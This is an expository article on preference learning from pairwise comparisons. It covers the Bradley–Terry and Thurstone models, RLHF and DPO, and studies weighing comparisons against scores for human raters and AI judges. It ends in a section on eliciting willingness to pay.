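# Learning from preference comparisons instead of reward scores, and the Borda count

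## Scores, comparisons and the model that links them

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from the choices they make between options. Its best-known use today is in training chatbots. Developers show people two or more answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train the chatbot to produce more answers of that kind. They could instead ask people to score each answer and train on the scores. Either way, they want a number for how good every possible answer is. Developers who train on choices therefore need a rule for turning those choices into numbers, and they usually use a statistical model that goes back to the 1920s.

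Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what they can do about a landlord who is keeping their deposit. The prompt is the *context* x, the situation in which a choice has to be made. The possible replies are the *actions*. Suppose there are three. Reply a sets out the steps in order, from a written demand to the small-claims court. Reply b is correct but vague, and reply c only recommends a lawyer. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every context. The chatbot is a policy, since it produces each reply to a prompt with some probability. A *reward function* r(x, a) gives a number for how good action a is in context x. Let the rewards of the three replies be 3, 1 and 0. Nobody observes these numbers, so the task is to recover them from raters' answers, or at least to recover enough to train a good policy.

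Asking a rater to score a reply from 1 to 7 gives *cardinal feedback*, which expresses how good each option is, or by how much one is better. Asking which of two replies is better gives *ordinal feedback*, which expresses only their order. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected both kinds from about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT models. To evaluate a model, the contractors rated the overall quality of its replies from 1 to 7. To produce training data for the reward model, they ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because four ranked replies contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36.

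### From rewards to win probabilities

Raters do not all choose alike. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model of comparisons therefore has to predict a probability. Write f(x, a, b) for the probability that a rater prefers action a to action b in context x, the *win probability* of a against b. The standard assumption, in the notation of Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, who go on to build their Borda function from it, is

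f(x, a, b) = ρ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where ρ is the *link function*, an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. Two actions with equal rewards each win half the time, and the win probabilities of a against b and of b against a add up to 1.

A group of raters can mostly prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The formula assumes that such cycles don't occur, because a's score would have to be higher than b's, b's higher than c's, and c's higher than a's. It also implies that the win probability for a against c can be calculated from the link function and the probabilities for a against b and b against c, without asking raters to compare a and c.

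The most common link function is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), and with it the formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*. The main alternative is the cumulative Gaussian, the S-shaped curve that belongs to the normal distribution, which gives the *Thurstone model*. For the three replies about the deposit they predict the following:

| Pair | Difference in reward | Logistic win probability | Gaussian win probability (difference divided by 1.7) |
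|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| a against c | 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| b against c | 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Dividing by 1.7 only puts the two curves on the same scale, after which they are hard to tell apart. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, compared choosing between them to choosing between two standard curves in biological assay. He preferred the logistic form largely because statisticians had developed more extensions of it.

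The logistic form is also convenient because its odds multiply. If each reply's strength is e raised to its reward, then a, b and c have strengths of about 20.1, 2.7 and 1. The probability that a beats b is a's strength divided by the sum of their two strengths. The odds are therefore about 7.4 to 1 for a over b and 2.7 to 1 for b over c, and their product, about 20 to 1, is the odds for a over c. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, the statistician I. J. Good proposed this multiplication rule in 1955 as a requirement in its own right, and the whole model follows from it.

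The oldest explanation of why a difference in reward produces a probability comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered an observer who compares two specimens of handwriting. The perceived excellence of each specimen varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If these variations follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for every specimen and no correlation between the two, the result is the Gaussian link function. Changing only the noise distribution gives the logistic link function. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it by adding to each reward an independent error from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used for extreme values such as the year's highest flood.

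Ernst Zermelo worked out the logistic model for chess tournaments at the end of the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley came to the subject through taste tests, which have no natural scale of measurement and in which tasters tire if they judge many samples at once. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the model to modern machine learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed raters pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a neural network to the raters' choices, treating a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. They used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned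 to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

### A scale without a zero

Adding 10 to every reward in the example gives the replies rewards of 13, 11 and 10. The differences are still 2, 3 and 1, so every win probability stays the same. The formula uses only these differences, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of rewards, whatever the link function, or reveal whether the three replies are all excellent or all terrible.

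People who fit these models set the zero point by convention. Thurstone took one specimen as the zero of his scale, and Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward function is unique only if the reward of some reference action is known. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the replies their contractors had written scored zero on average.

The constant can even differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. So if raters only compare replies to the same prompt, a reward of 3 for advice on a deposit and 5 for a birthday poem is not evidence that the poem is the better reply.

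Stretching the scale does change the model's predictions. Doubling the rewards to 6, 2 and 0 raises the predicted probability that a beats b from 0.88 to 0.98, a prediction that data could refute. The size of a gap therefore has meaning in the model, but its unit comes from the inconsistency of the raters. Thurstone made this explicit in his simplest case, where he used the spread of an observer's fluctuating impressions as the unit of measurement.

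A win probability is ambiguous because inconsistency can have two different causes. A probability of 0.88 could describe one rater who picks a in 88 of 100 comparisons, or 100 raters who never waver, 88 of whom prefer a. Thurstone treated these cases separately. He regarded the normal distribution as part of the definition of the scale for a single observer, but as an assumption for a group, safe only if the judges do not fall into camps that favour or dislike particular features of what they are judging.

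Groups do split, and an early example comes from Bradley and Terry. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in only 1 of its 10 comparisons, while the second judge chose it in 7 of 10 and liked it best. Bradley fitted the model to each judge separately and then to both together. The pooled fit put the first diet last, with a strength of 0.25 against 0.43 and 0.33 for the others, and came close to finding no difference between the diets. The judges had opposing preferences, which a single set of strengths could not represent. Elsewhere Bradley reported that the model usually fitted his food and consumer data well. Where it failed, the cause was often an item with some characteristic that the others lacked.

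### Training on comparisons: RLHF and DPO

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the Bradley–Terry model to train a policy in two stages. The starting point, called the *reference policy*, is normally a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good replies written by people.

In the first stage, developers fit a *reward model*, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. The raw material is a collection of comparisons, each with a winning reply w and a losing reply l. For each comparison the network incurs the *comparison loss*

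loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. If the network currently gives 3 to reply a and 1 to reply b, and the rater chose a, the loss is 0.13. If the rater chose b, it is 2.13, and training pushes the two rewards closer together. Over many comparisons the pushes balance when the predicted win probability matches the observed frequency. Should 88 raters in 100 choose a, a network free to fit that pair alone would settle on a gap of 1.99. The formula is now so widespread that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats a reward model derived from Bradley–Terry as the canonical kind.

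If all 100 raters choose a, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap fits best. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps every predicted win probability at 0.95. They also thought this assumption was realistic, because people still make occasional mistakes however obvious the right answer is.

In the second stage the policy generates replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left to itself this process would drift towards strange replies unlike any that the raters had compared, where the reward model's numbers are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models in which raters picked the best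 of four replies, already has this penalty. Writing π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the aim is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the replies the policy produces. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

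The exact solution to this problem is a policy that gives each reply its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy produces replies a, b and c with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. With β = 1 the best policy produces them with probabilities of 71%, 24% and 5%. With β = 5 the penalty dominates and the vague reply b remains the most likely, at 48%. RLHF therefore produces a policy that favours replies with high rewards, to a degree that depends on β and the reference policy, rather than one that always picks the reply with the highest reward. Adding a constant to the rewards makes no difference here either, because the rescaling cancels it.

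*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs that solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best policy, up to a constant for each prompt:

r(x, a) = β log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) + a constant that depends only on x

The constant would be impractical to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible reply. But the comparison loss contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the constant drops out. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

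loss = −log σ( β log( π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ) )

We can check this with the numbers above. With β = 1, reply a went from 20% to 71% and reply b from 50% to 24%. The logarithms of these ratios of new to old probability are about 1.26 and −0.74, which differ by 2, the original gap in reward. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model and without generating new replies during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the two-stage method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. The σ in DPO still comes from the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO also assumes that one reward function explains all the raters' choices.

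## Are comparisons easier and more reliable than scores?

Christiano and colleagues said they collected comparisons because people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring. This reason is easily confused with two others, so three claims need separating: that comparing takes less time, that a comparison is wrong less often than a score, and that a system trained on comparisons ends up better than one trained on scores. One can be true when another is false. A rater can answer quickly but badly, and a learning algorithm can struggle with scores that contain no errors.

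### Speed and errors on seven tasks

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured both speed and errors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They set seven tasks and recruited 100 workers for each. Some workers, picked at random, gave a number for every item, such as the distance between two American cities or the age of a person in a photograph. The rest saw the same items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number.

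To compare the two formats, Shah and colleagues converted the scores into choices. If a worker estimated one distance at 900 miles and the next at 700, that counted as choosing the first. Two equal numbers counted as half an error. Five of the tasks had correct answers, and random guessing on them would produce an error of 50%. The other two, rating advertising taglines and judging how relevant images were to a search for "Internet", had no correct answers, so their error is the share of answers on which workers disagreed with one another.

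*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) republished the results with some different figures. The table gives both versions, listing comparisons before scores.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median time, 2014 | Median time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% v 18% | 6% v 17% | 98 v 181 s | 98 v 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% v 17% | 13% v 17% | 31 v 70 s | 31 v 70 s |
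| Distances between cities | 17% v 46% | 17% v 20% | 84 v 305 s | 84 v 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% v 46% | 40% v 42% | 144 v 525 s | 316 v 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% v 31% | 20% v 29% | 66 v 134 s | 66 v 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% v 31% | 44% v 42% | 251 v 342 s | 251 v 342 s |
| Search results | 22% v 27% | 31% v 35% | 105 v 185 s | 105 v 185 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparisons have lower error than scores on all seven tasks. In the 2015 figures, comparisons have slightly higher error on taglines, and their very large advantage on city distances almost disappears. A time of 144 seconds is in the spelling row in the 2014 table but in the distance row in the 2015 table, which suggests that some entries in the earlier table were misplaced. The later figures are probably more reliable.

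In the 2015 figures, workers who compared finished between 27% and 56% sooner, but they also seem to have given half as many answers, so the shorter times don't show that each comparison was faster. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, reanalysed six of the seven tasks, which had 74 items between them, and counted 3,688 choices, direct and converted. With 100 workers per task, that is about 37 choices for every 74 items, so each item apparently appeared in only one pair. If so, a worker who took 31 seconds over the ten photographs made five comparisons, at about 6 seconds each, while one who took 70 seconds made ten estimates, at 7 seconds each. For city distances, each comparison took slightly longer than each estimate, at 10.5 seconds against 9.

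Raters get through a batch of items faster by comparing them than by scoring them, but a single comparison takes about as long as a single score. Whether time per batch or time per answer matters depends on the job. For example, scoring five chatbot replies takes five answers, while comparing every pair takes ten.

In the 2015 figures, the gaps in error rate between the two formats for circles and piano notes are larger than chance would readily produce. The 4-point gap for ages could easily be due to chance, since it is based on only roughly 250 answers in each format. Both groups did poorly on spelling. The experiment supports the claim that comparisons contain fewer errors, but mainly for things people can see or hear. It does not support the claim for taglines, the task closest to judging a piece of writing among the seven tested.

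### Why converted scores differ from direct comparisons

In theory, learning from scores should never do worse than learning from comparisons. If a rater gives reply a 6 points and reply b 3, we learn that the rater prefers a and by how much. Converting the scores into a choice discards the size of the gap, and it can't add information, by a theorem of information theory called the *data processing inequality*.

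The argument assumes that people compare two things by privately scoring each one and checking which score is higher. If they did, direct comparisons and converted scores would contain the same errors. But for circles, direct comparisons were wrong 6% of the time and converted scores 17%. Someone who sees two circles side by side can tell which is larger without estimating how much of its box either one fills.

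Rastogi and colleagues tested the assumption on the other six tasks together. They pooled all the choices, repeatedly reshuffled them between the two formats, and checked how often a reshuffled set showed as large a difference as the real one. The probability of this was 0.003. The test shows that the formats produce different answers, but not which answers are better. It also shuffles individual choices instead of keeping each worker's choices together, so if a worker's choices are correlated, the evidence is weaker than the figure implies.

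Another weakness of scores is that each rater uses the scale differently. Suppose a generous rater scores the vague reply b at 6, and a strict rater scores the detailed reply a at 5. Both would choose a over b, yet their scores put b ahead. A rater's scale can also drift, for example if they become stricter over an afternoon as they see more good replies. Statisticians call this a problem of *calibration*. Comparisons avoid it because the rater applies one standard to both replies at the same moment. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores would correct for constant generosity, but not for drift or for a rater who gives only 1s and 7s.

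Calibration can't explain much of the gap in the table. Shah and colleagues converted scores into comparisons by comparing each worker's answer with the same worker's next answer, which removes differences between workers and leaves little time for a worker's scale to drift. The extra errors on circles must therefore come mostly from the act of scoring. Differences between personal scales cause errors when someone pools scores from several people.

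Shah and colleagues also ran a pooled test on three of the tasks. They drew five workers from each format at random, estimated the value of every item from the five workers' answers, and repeated this 100 times. To check the order of the items they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one:

| Task | Order (tau), comparisons v scores | Squared error, comparisons v scores |
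|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.28 v 0.13 | 0.36 v 0.35 |
| Distances between cities | 0.55 v 0.09 | 0.17 v 0.33 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.51 v 0.30 | 0.44 v 0.51 |

Comparisons recovered the order better every time. For the values, where a lower squared error is better, the difference is clear only for the distances. I would not put much weight on that difference, because the distances row is identical in the 2014 and 2015 papers, although the reported share of wrongly ordered distances fell from 46% to 20%. I would expect a tau of 0.09 if workers got 46% of pairs wrong. If they got only 20% wrong, their scales must have differed so much that pooling five people's guesses destroyed an order that each of them had mostly right.

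### How much less noise is enough

A comparison can contain fewer errors and still be worth less, since it provides at most one bit of information. Shah and colleagues worked out how these two effects trade off. Suppose there are d items and a budget of n answers, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. A score is the item's true quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison follows the Thurstone model, with σ_o as the standard deviation of the error in the perceived difference. The *minimax risk* is the error that the best method of estimation makes in its worst case. Measured as squared error per item, it is

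scores: risk = σ_c² × d/n

comparisons: 0.0008 κ × σ_o² × d/n ≤ risk ≤ (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

The formula for scores describes simple averaging, with n/d scores for each item. For comparisons, Shah and colleagues could only place the risk between two bounds. κ is Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and B is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average. κ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the items spread out, because when everyone prefers the same item, we learn almost nothing about how much better it is.

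Both formulas contain the same factor d/n, so the choice between formats depends on the noise in each and the spread of the items, not on the number of items or answers. Comparisons are sure to be the better choice if their noise is low enough that (5/κ²) × σ_o² is less than σ_c².

Since κ is at most 1/4, the bounds guarantee that comparisons do better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons, and that scores do better only if comparisons are more than 70 times as noisy as scores. Almost every real case falls between these two thresholds, and Shah and colleagues left the exact boundary to later work.

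A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful answer when the items are close in quality. Measuring the differences between items directly, with noise σ_o, would give a risk of about half of σ_o² × d/n, because each answer gives information about two items. Recording only the winner keeps 2/π, or 64%, of that information, which raises the risk to about (π/4) × σ_o² × d/n. Comparisons therefore beat scores if σ_o is below about 1.13 × σ_c. Raters who compared by subtracting one private score from another would have a σ_o of 1.41 × σ_c, so scores would do better, as the data processing inequality requires. To break even, people have to compare with about 20% less noise than subtraction would produce. That seems easily achievable for circles and much less certain for taglines.

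All of this assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. If they compare items only in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, errors accumulate. Shah and colleagues showed that the total squared error can grow at least as fast as d³/n, instead of d²/n.

They advise anyone choosing a format to try both on a few items whose true values are known, and to measure the noise in each. This works for city distances, but chatbot replies have no known true values. Developers can only measure how often raters agree, which doesn't separate carelessness from real differences in taste.

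### Learning from answers without errors

Christiano and colleagues tested learning from comparisons against learning from scores, using a program that knew the true reward in each task in place of human raters. In one condition, the program reported which of two video clips had the higher total reward, and the reward model learned to predict the winner. In the other, it reported a clip's total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimizing the squared error.

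On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than scores. On the Atari games, the two formats gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better across games. Christiano and colleagues thought this was probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal in the robot tasks, which made scores hard to predict. If one clip has a total reward of 1,000 and two others have totals of 1 and 2, a model trained to minimise squared error mainly fits the first clip and may never learn to tell the other two apart. When the model is trained on comparisons, the comparison between those two counts as much as any other. The Atari games avoided this difficulty because the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign.

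The scores in this experiment were perfect, so the result isn't evidence about how reliable people are. It supports the claim that comparisons can be easier to learn from, but only for one way of fitting scores and for tasks where rewards vary widely in size. A different way of rescaling the scores might have closed the gap. Christiano and colleagues gave no figures to support the claim that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

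"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" measured the effect of human errors by comparing people's answers with a program's. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task where they were better because raters had been told to favour a robot that stood upright. On most of the Atari games, people did about as well as the program or slightly worse, and they often matched the program's results when it gave 40% fewer answers than they did. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over an average pair. When the clips were very short, raters spent much of their effort working out what was going on. Longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

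### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot replies

Circles and robots are some way from judging text. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of feedback on replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They took 500 pairs of replies. One group of 13 Mechanical Turk workers rated each reply on its own from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the two replies in each pair and could also call them equal. Four workers judged each item. When Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into preferences, these differed from the direct comparisons in about 59% of the pairs. (Their text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI model, but their tables have the figures the other way round.)

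Most of this disagreement involves ties. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

The disagreement between ratings and comparisons should be judged against how much people who compare disagree with one another. Bansal and colleagues checked how often a fourth worker's comparison matched the combined verdict of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. If we apply the same rule to their table of ratings against comparisons, the two formats agree 63% of the time, so switching format made about as much difference as switching to another person. The format probably does have some real effect, because the table combines three workers' answers in each format, which removes some of the noise and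 should have made agreement higher. But the effect is much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

The evidence for such an effect is better for the AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which Bansal and colleagues ran on a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its answers. Its ratings and comparisons also differed in 58% of cases, over 42,000 pairs. GPT-4's differed in 50% of cases, on a much smaller sample. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7 for two replies shown side by side, and the preferences these implied differed from those based on separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing the other reply changes the judgement more than being asked for a choice instead of a score.

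Bansal and colleagues think that raters attend to different qualities when they compare replies than when they rate them one at a time. In one of their examples, the workers who compared two replies chose the denser one because the other seemed dull. The workers who rated each reply separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for ignoring part of the instructions. Neither judgment was clearly a mistake. Without a correct answer to check against, the study can't determine which format is more reliable, but it does show that the two aren't interchangeable.

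Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 replies and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. Human workers judged the selected replies against replies from an older OpenAI model. When they judged by comparing, Alpaca's replies won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the ratings-trained model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained model. When they judged by rating, the gains over unselected replies were 5 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

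Judges in each format thus preferred the model trained on that format. Comparison judges preferred the comparison-trained model by 6 points. Rating judges preferred the ratings-trained model by less than 1 point, which is too little to mean anything with 553 prompts. The larger margin is some evidence that comparisons are better for learning, but the comparison-trained model also had more training data, since Bansal and colleagues bought 46,500 comparisons for $600 and 24,600 ratings for $150. Because judges favoured the model trained on their own format, a developer who evaluates models only by comparison will tend to conclude that comparisons were the right thing to train on.

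### AI judges

The case for comparisons looks weaker when language models replace human raters, as they increasingly do. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features sway such judges. They took pairs of replies from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and recorded which reply each AI judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing reply to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep its factual claims unchanged, including any errors. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two replies, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. All four judges, open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

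A judge that gave every reply the same score would never flip either, so a low flip rate could mean that the judge can't tell good replies from bad ones. Tripathi and colleagues ran a second experiment that largely answers this objection. They wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and told the judges to consider nothing else. Whether scoring or comparing, the judges could tell a reply that followed the rules from one that broke them. But when the reply that broke one or two rules also sounded confident, comparisons became much less accurate, while scores stayed about as accurate. When two replies followed the rules equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

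These results are evidence against the claim that comparisons contain fewer errors, at least for AI judges of this kind. Tripathi and colleagues tested no human raters, so the results may not hold for people.

Other experiments with AI judges favour comparisons. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had language models judge qualities of political texts, such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. Comparisons gave better measurements than plain scores from 1 to 9, because the models kept giving the same few numbers. One model gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But a language model assigns a probability to every number it could give, and when Licht and colleagues averaged the numbers using those probabilities as weights, scores did as well as comparisons or better. Tripathi and colleagues also calculated their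 scores this way, which may partly explain why scores did so well in their tests.

Licht and colleagues also found that training models on comparisons took less data than training them to predict scores. With as few as 1,000 human comparisons, small models could match or beat much larger ones that were given only instructions. The reference measure in all these tests came from human comparisons, which may have biased the results.

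In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six open models how hard the questions in two medical licensing exams were. They checked the models' comparisons and ratings against real candidates' results, which don't depend on either format. Comparisons predicted difficulty better than ratings did on both exams.

These results probably differ from Tripathi's because the material differs. Exam questions vary in difficulty, often by a little, and a comparison forces the judge to look for the difference. Tripathi's matched pairs had no relevant difference to find, so the judge chose by tone. Neither result necessarily holds for stronger judges. Xiong and colleagues combined the open models' comparisons with other signals and reached rank correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 with the true difficulty. Claude Opus 5, a far more capable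 model, reached 0.443 and 0.488 with one plain score per question.

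## What a comparison leaves out: strength of preference

Even an error-free comparison doesn't record how much better the winner is. Suppose one chatbot reply gives the right dose of a medicine and another gives a dangerous one, while two replies to a different prompt differ only in a spelling mistake. Raters will choose the right dose and the right spelling, and developers will record one win for each. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which model A corrects a medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and model B has slightly better wording on two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more useful.

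Strength of preference would not matter if a model could always give the best available reply, because the order of the replies is enough to identify the best one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) therefore argues that a reward model only needs to put replies in the right order. This is enough for a developer who generates several replies and keeps the best one, but not for choosing between policies that produce different replies with different probabilities. For example, the three replies about the landlord, a, b and c, have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. A policy that produces a half the time and c half the time has an average reward of 1.5, which beats always producing b. If b's reward were 2, the order would be the same, but always producing b would be better.

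Trade-offs also arise between prompts, because the same network has to answer all of them. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it started. Training improved some answers at the expense of others, without any data on which mattered more.

### Reading strength from choice frequencies

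The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from the share of raters who hold it, so a larger majority for a reply means a wider gap in reward. This is reasonable when raters waver over small differences and agree on large ones. But nearly everyone chooses a correct spelling over a misspelling and a correct dose over a wrong one, so the model assigns the two improvements about the same gap in reward. The share of raters who choose a reply depends on how easily they can see that it is better, which can differ from how much the improvement matters.

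Even where agreement does reflect strength, near-unanimous choices measure it poorly. If the true gap is 2, an estimate from the choices of 100 raters has a standard error of about 0.3. If the true gap is 6, only one rater in 400 picks the worse reply, and the same precision takes about 4,300 raters. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves more generally that, for linear reward functions, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

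Developers rarely have even 100 raters for a pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. The Arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In typical reward-model training data, each reply appears in only one comparison. A single choice gives a frequency of 0% or 100%, which doesn't measure the strength of that preference.

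Reward models compensate for this by pooling evidence from similar replies to similar prompts. Sun and colleagues showed that a neural network can learn the true win probabilities this way, given enough data and some conditions on the reward function. But turning those probabilities into rewards also requires raters' errors to follow the same distribution for every prompt. The spelling example violates this requirement, because raters can agree on a trivial improvement only if their judgements vary much less on that prompt than on others.

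Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add that developers would have to know in advance how inconsistency in choices relates to strength of preference, and that under some natural relationships the information about strength is lost. Suppose replies win in proportion to their value. A reply worth 90 then beats one worth 30 in 75% of comparisons, and a reply worth 9 beats one worth 3 equally often, so no number of comparisons can distinguish an improvement of 60 from an improvement of 6.

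### Agreeing on every prompt but not on the model

Whitfill and Slocum proved that the problem is not specific to Bradley–Terry. Their theorem covers every method that learns only from records of a prompt, two replies to it and which of the two is better. It has four premises:

1. There is a single preference to satisfy, which they take to be the developer's, and it ranks whole models.
2. This preference obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory. It can rank any two models, it contains no cycles, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two models with a third in the same proportion doesn't change their order. It follows that a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the average reward of its replies.
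3. Preferences between replies follow from preferences between models. Reply a is better than reply b if replacing b with a, and changing nothing else, always improves the model.
4. Training can reach only some models, because the network has a limited size and has to stay close to the reference policy.

The theorem states that no algorithm can pick the best reachable model for every possible preference and every set of reachable models.

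The proof needs only two models and two prompts. A hospital and a publisher are each choosing a chatbot. They agree that model A gives the better answer to a question about a dose and that model B is better at correcting a manuscript. But the hospital values the better dose answer at 10 and the better corrections at 1, while the publisher values them at 1 and 3. The hospital should therefore get model A and the publisher model B. Because their comparisons are identical, any algorithm that uses only comparisons must give both the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more comparisons can't help, because the new ones would be identical too. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, meaning that two different answers fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

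Whitfill and Slocum also worked out how much of the reward function a developer needs to know. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all models in the same way exactly when

r₁(x, a) = k × r₂(x, a) + c(x)

for some positive number k. The constant c(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, which is the same freedom that DPO relies on. But k has to be the same for all prompts, and comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't establish that. Asking the hospital about gambles, such as a 50% chance of the best dose answer against a mediocre one for certain, wouldn't help either. Its answers would reveal how large one difference is relative to another on the dose prompt, but not relative to anything in the manuscript.

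The theorem shows that failure is possible, but not that it is common or serious. A developer who already knows that medical prompts matter most can give them more weight. The proof covers only comparisons between replies. The question of which of two improvements matters more is also ordinal, and the hospital and the publisher would answer it differently. The problem arises even for a single developer with a single set of priorities, so it doesn't depend on raters disagreeing.

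To quantify the worst case, Zhao and colleagues model training as deciding which of m strategies a language model should apply to each prompt, when the model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every prompt. For any algorithm that learns from comparisons, even unlimited and error-free ones, there are utilities for which the best reachable model's utility exceeds the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. Comparisons are most likely to undervalue strategies that usually lose by a little and occasionally win by a lot.

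Zhao and colleagues think that checking one's own work brings small, frequent losses and large gains, since it wastes time on easy problems and rescues hard ones. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning problems, generated two correct solutions to each, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro stand in for a human rater. In a large majority of cases, it chose the solution that never reconsidered a step. The experiment demonstrates the losses but can't demonstrate the gains, because it left out every problem on which reconsidering turned a wrong answer into a right one.

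Developers may need only a little information about strength of preference to limit the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier result from voting theory that asking a number of cardinal questions proportional to (log m)² keeps the loss below a fixed factor, however many strategies there are.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters for an amount of money. A rater picks the better of two replies and then enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this *willingness to pay* and have long used it to value things that have no market price, such as clean air. If w is the amount for moving from reply b to reply a, the reward model minimises

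loss = ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) − w )²

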